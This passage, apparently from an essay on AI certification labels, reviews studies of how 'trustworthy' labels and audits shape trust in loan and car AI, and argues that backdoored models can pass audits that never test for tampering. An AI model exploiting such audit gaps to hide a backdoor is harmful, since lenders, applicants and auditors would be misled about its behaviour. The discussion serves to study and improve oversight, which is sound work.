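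The word used to describe an AI system can change how people see it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording did not significantly change their judgments of particular situations, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI saw it as more benevolent and easier to use, neither of which has any bearing on whether the car can be tampered with.

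The label in the Swiss study covers 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Examples include encrypting data in transit, keeping the service running and treating users equally. A lender could do all of these things with a model trained on the 20 invented borrowers. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a label without measures of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of those surveyed thought the label addressed their concerns, but 71% said it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision.

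### Trusting the auditor instead

One could object that people don't need to detect robustness themselves if they can trust a competent auditor, just as they don't need to test a car's brakes.

This is a good reply, but it works only if the label depends on the property people take it to show. Suppose half of all loan models are fragile and every robust one gets the label. By the formula from the market experiment, if the audit wrongly passes a third of the fragile models, 75% of labelled models are robust. If the auditor never tests for tampering, fragile models get the label just as easily, and only 50% of labelled models are robust, the same share as among all models. Applicants may trust labelled models more in both cases, since the label looks the same to them.

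Auditors also need enough access to do their work. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies often restrict outsiders' access to their systems, citing trade secrets, privacy and security, and that this makes it easier to misrepresent how well a system performs. Internal auditors have better access, but Scharowski and colleagues note that companies typically don't publish what they find. Access to the training process matters most for backdoors that no practical test of the finished model can find. A mathematical certificate can also support a label, provided the label states how much tampering the proof covers.

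People in these studies seem to understand part of the problem. Those interviewed in Switzerland wanted an independent body to award the label, and wanted to know how it chose its criteria. The lender could meet both wishes with a short statement of who tested the model, when, and against what kind of tampering. We don't know whether applicants would understand this statement, though participants in the market experiment made good use of a single accuracy score.

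An overstated label can also make people less vigilant. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and poor performance disappointed them more if the system was certified. But users can correct their trust this way only if they see errors, and a backdoored model doesn't make visible errors in ordinary use.

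A lender's protection against dishonest applications depends partly on how carefully its loan officers check them. Suppose the model wrongly approves half of all dishonest applications, and the loan officer catches half of those by checking payslips, so a quarter get through. If a label on the model makes the officer check less carefully and catch only a quarter of the wrongly approved applications, 37.5% of dishonest applications get through, even though the model is the same.
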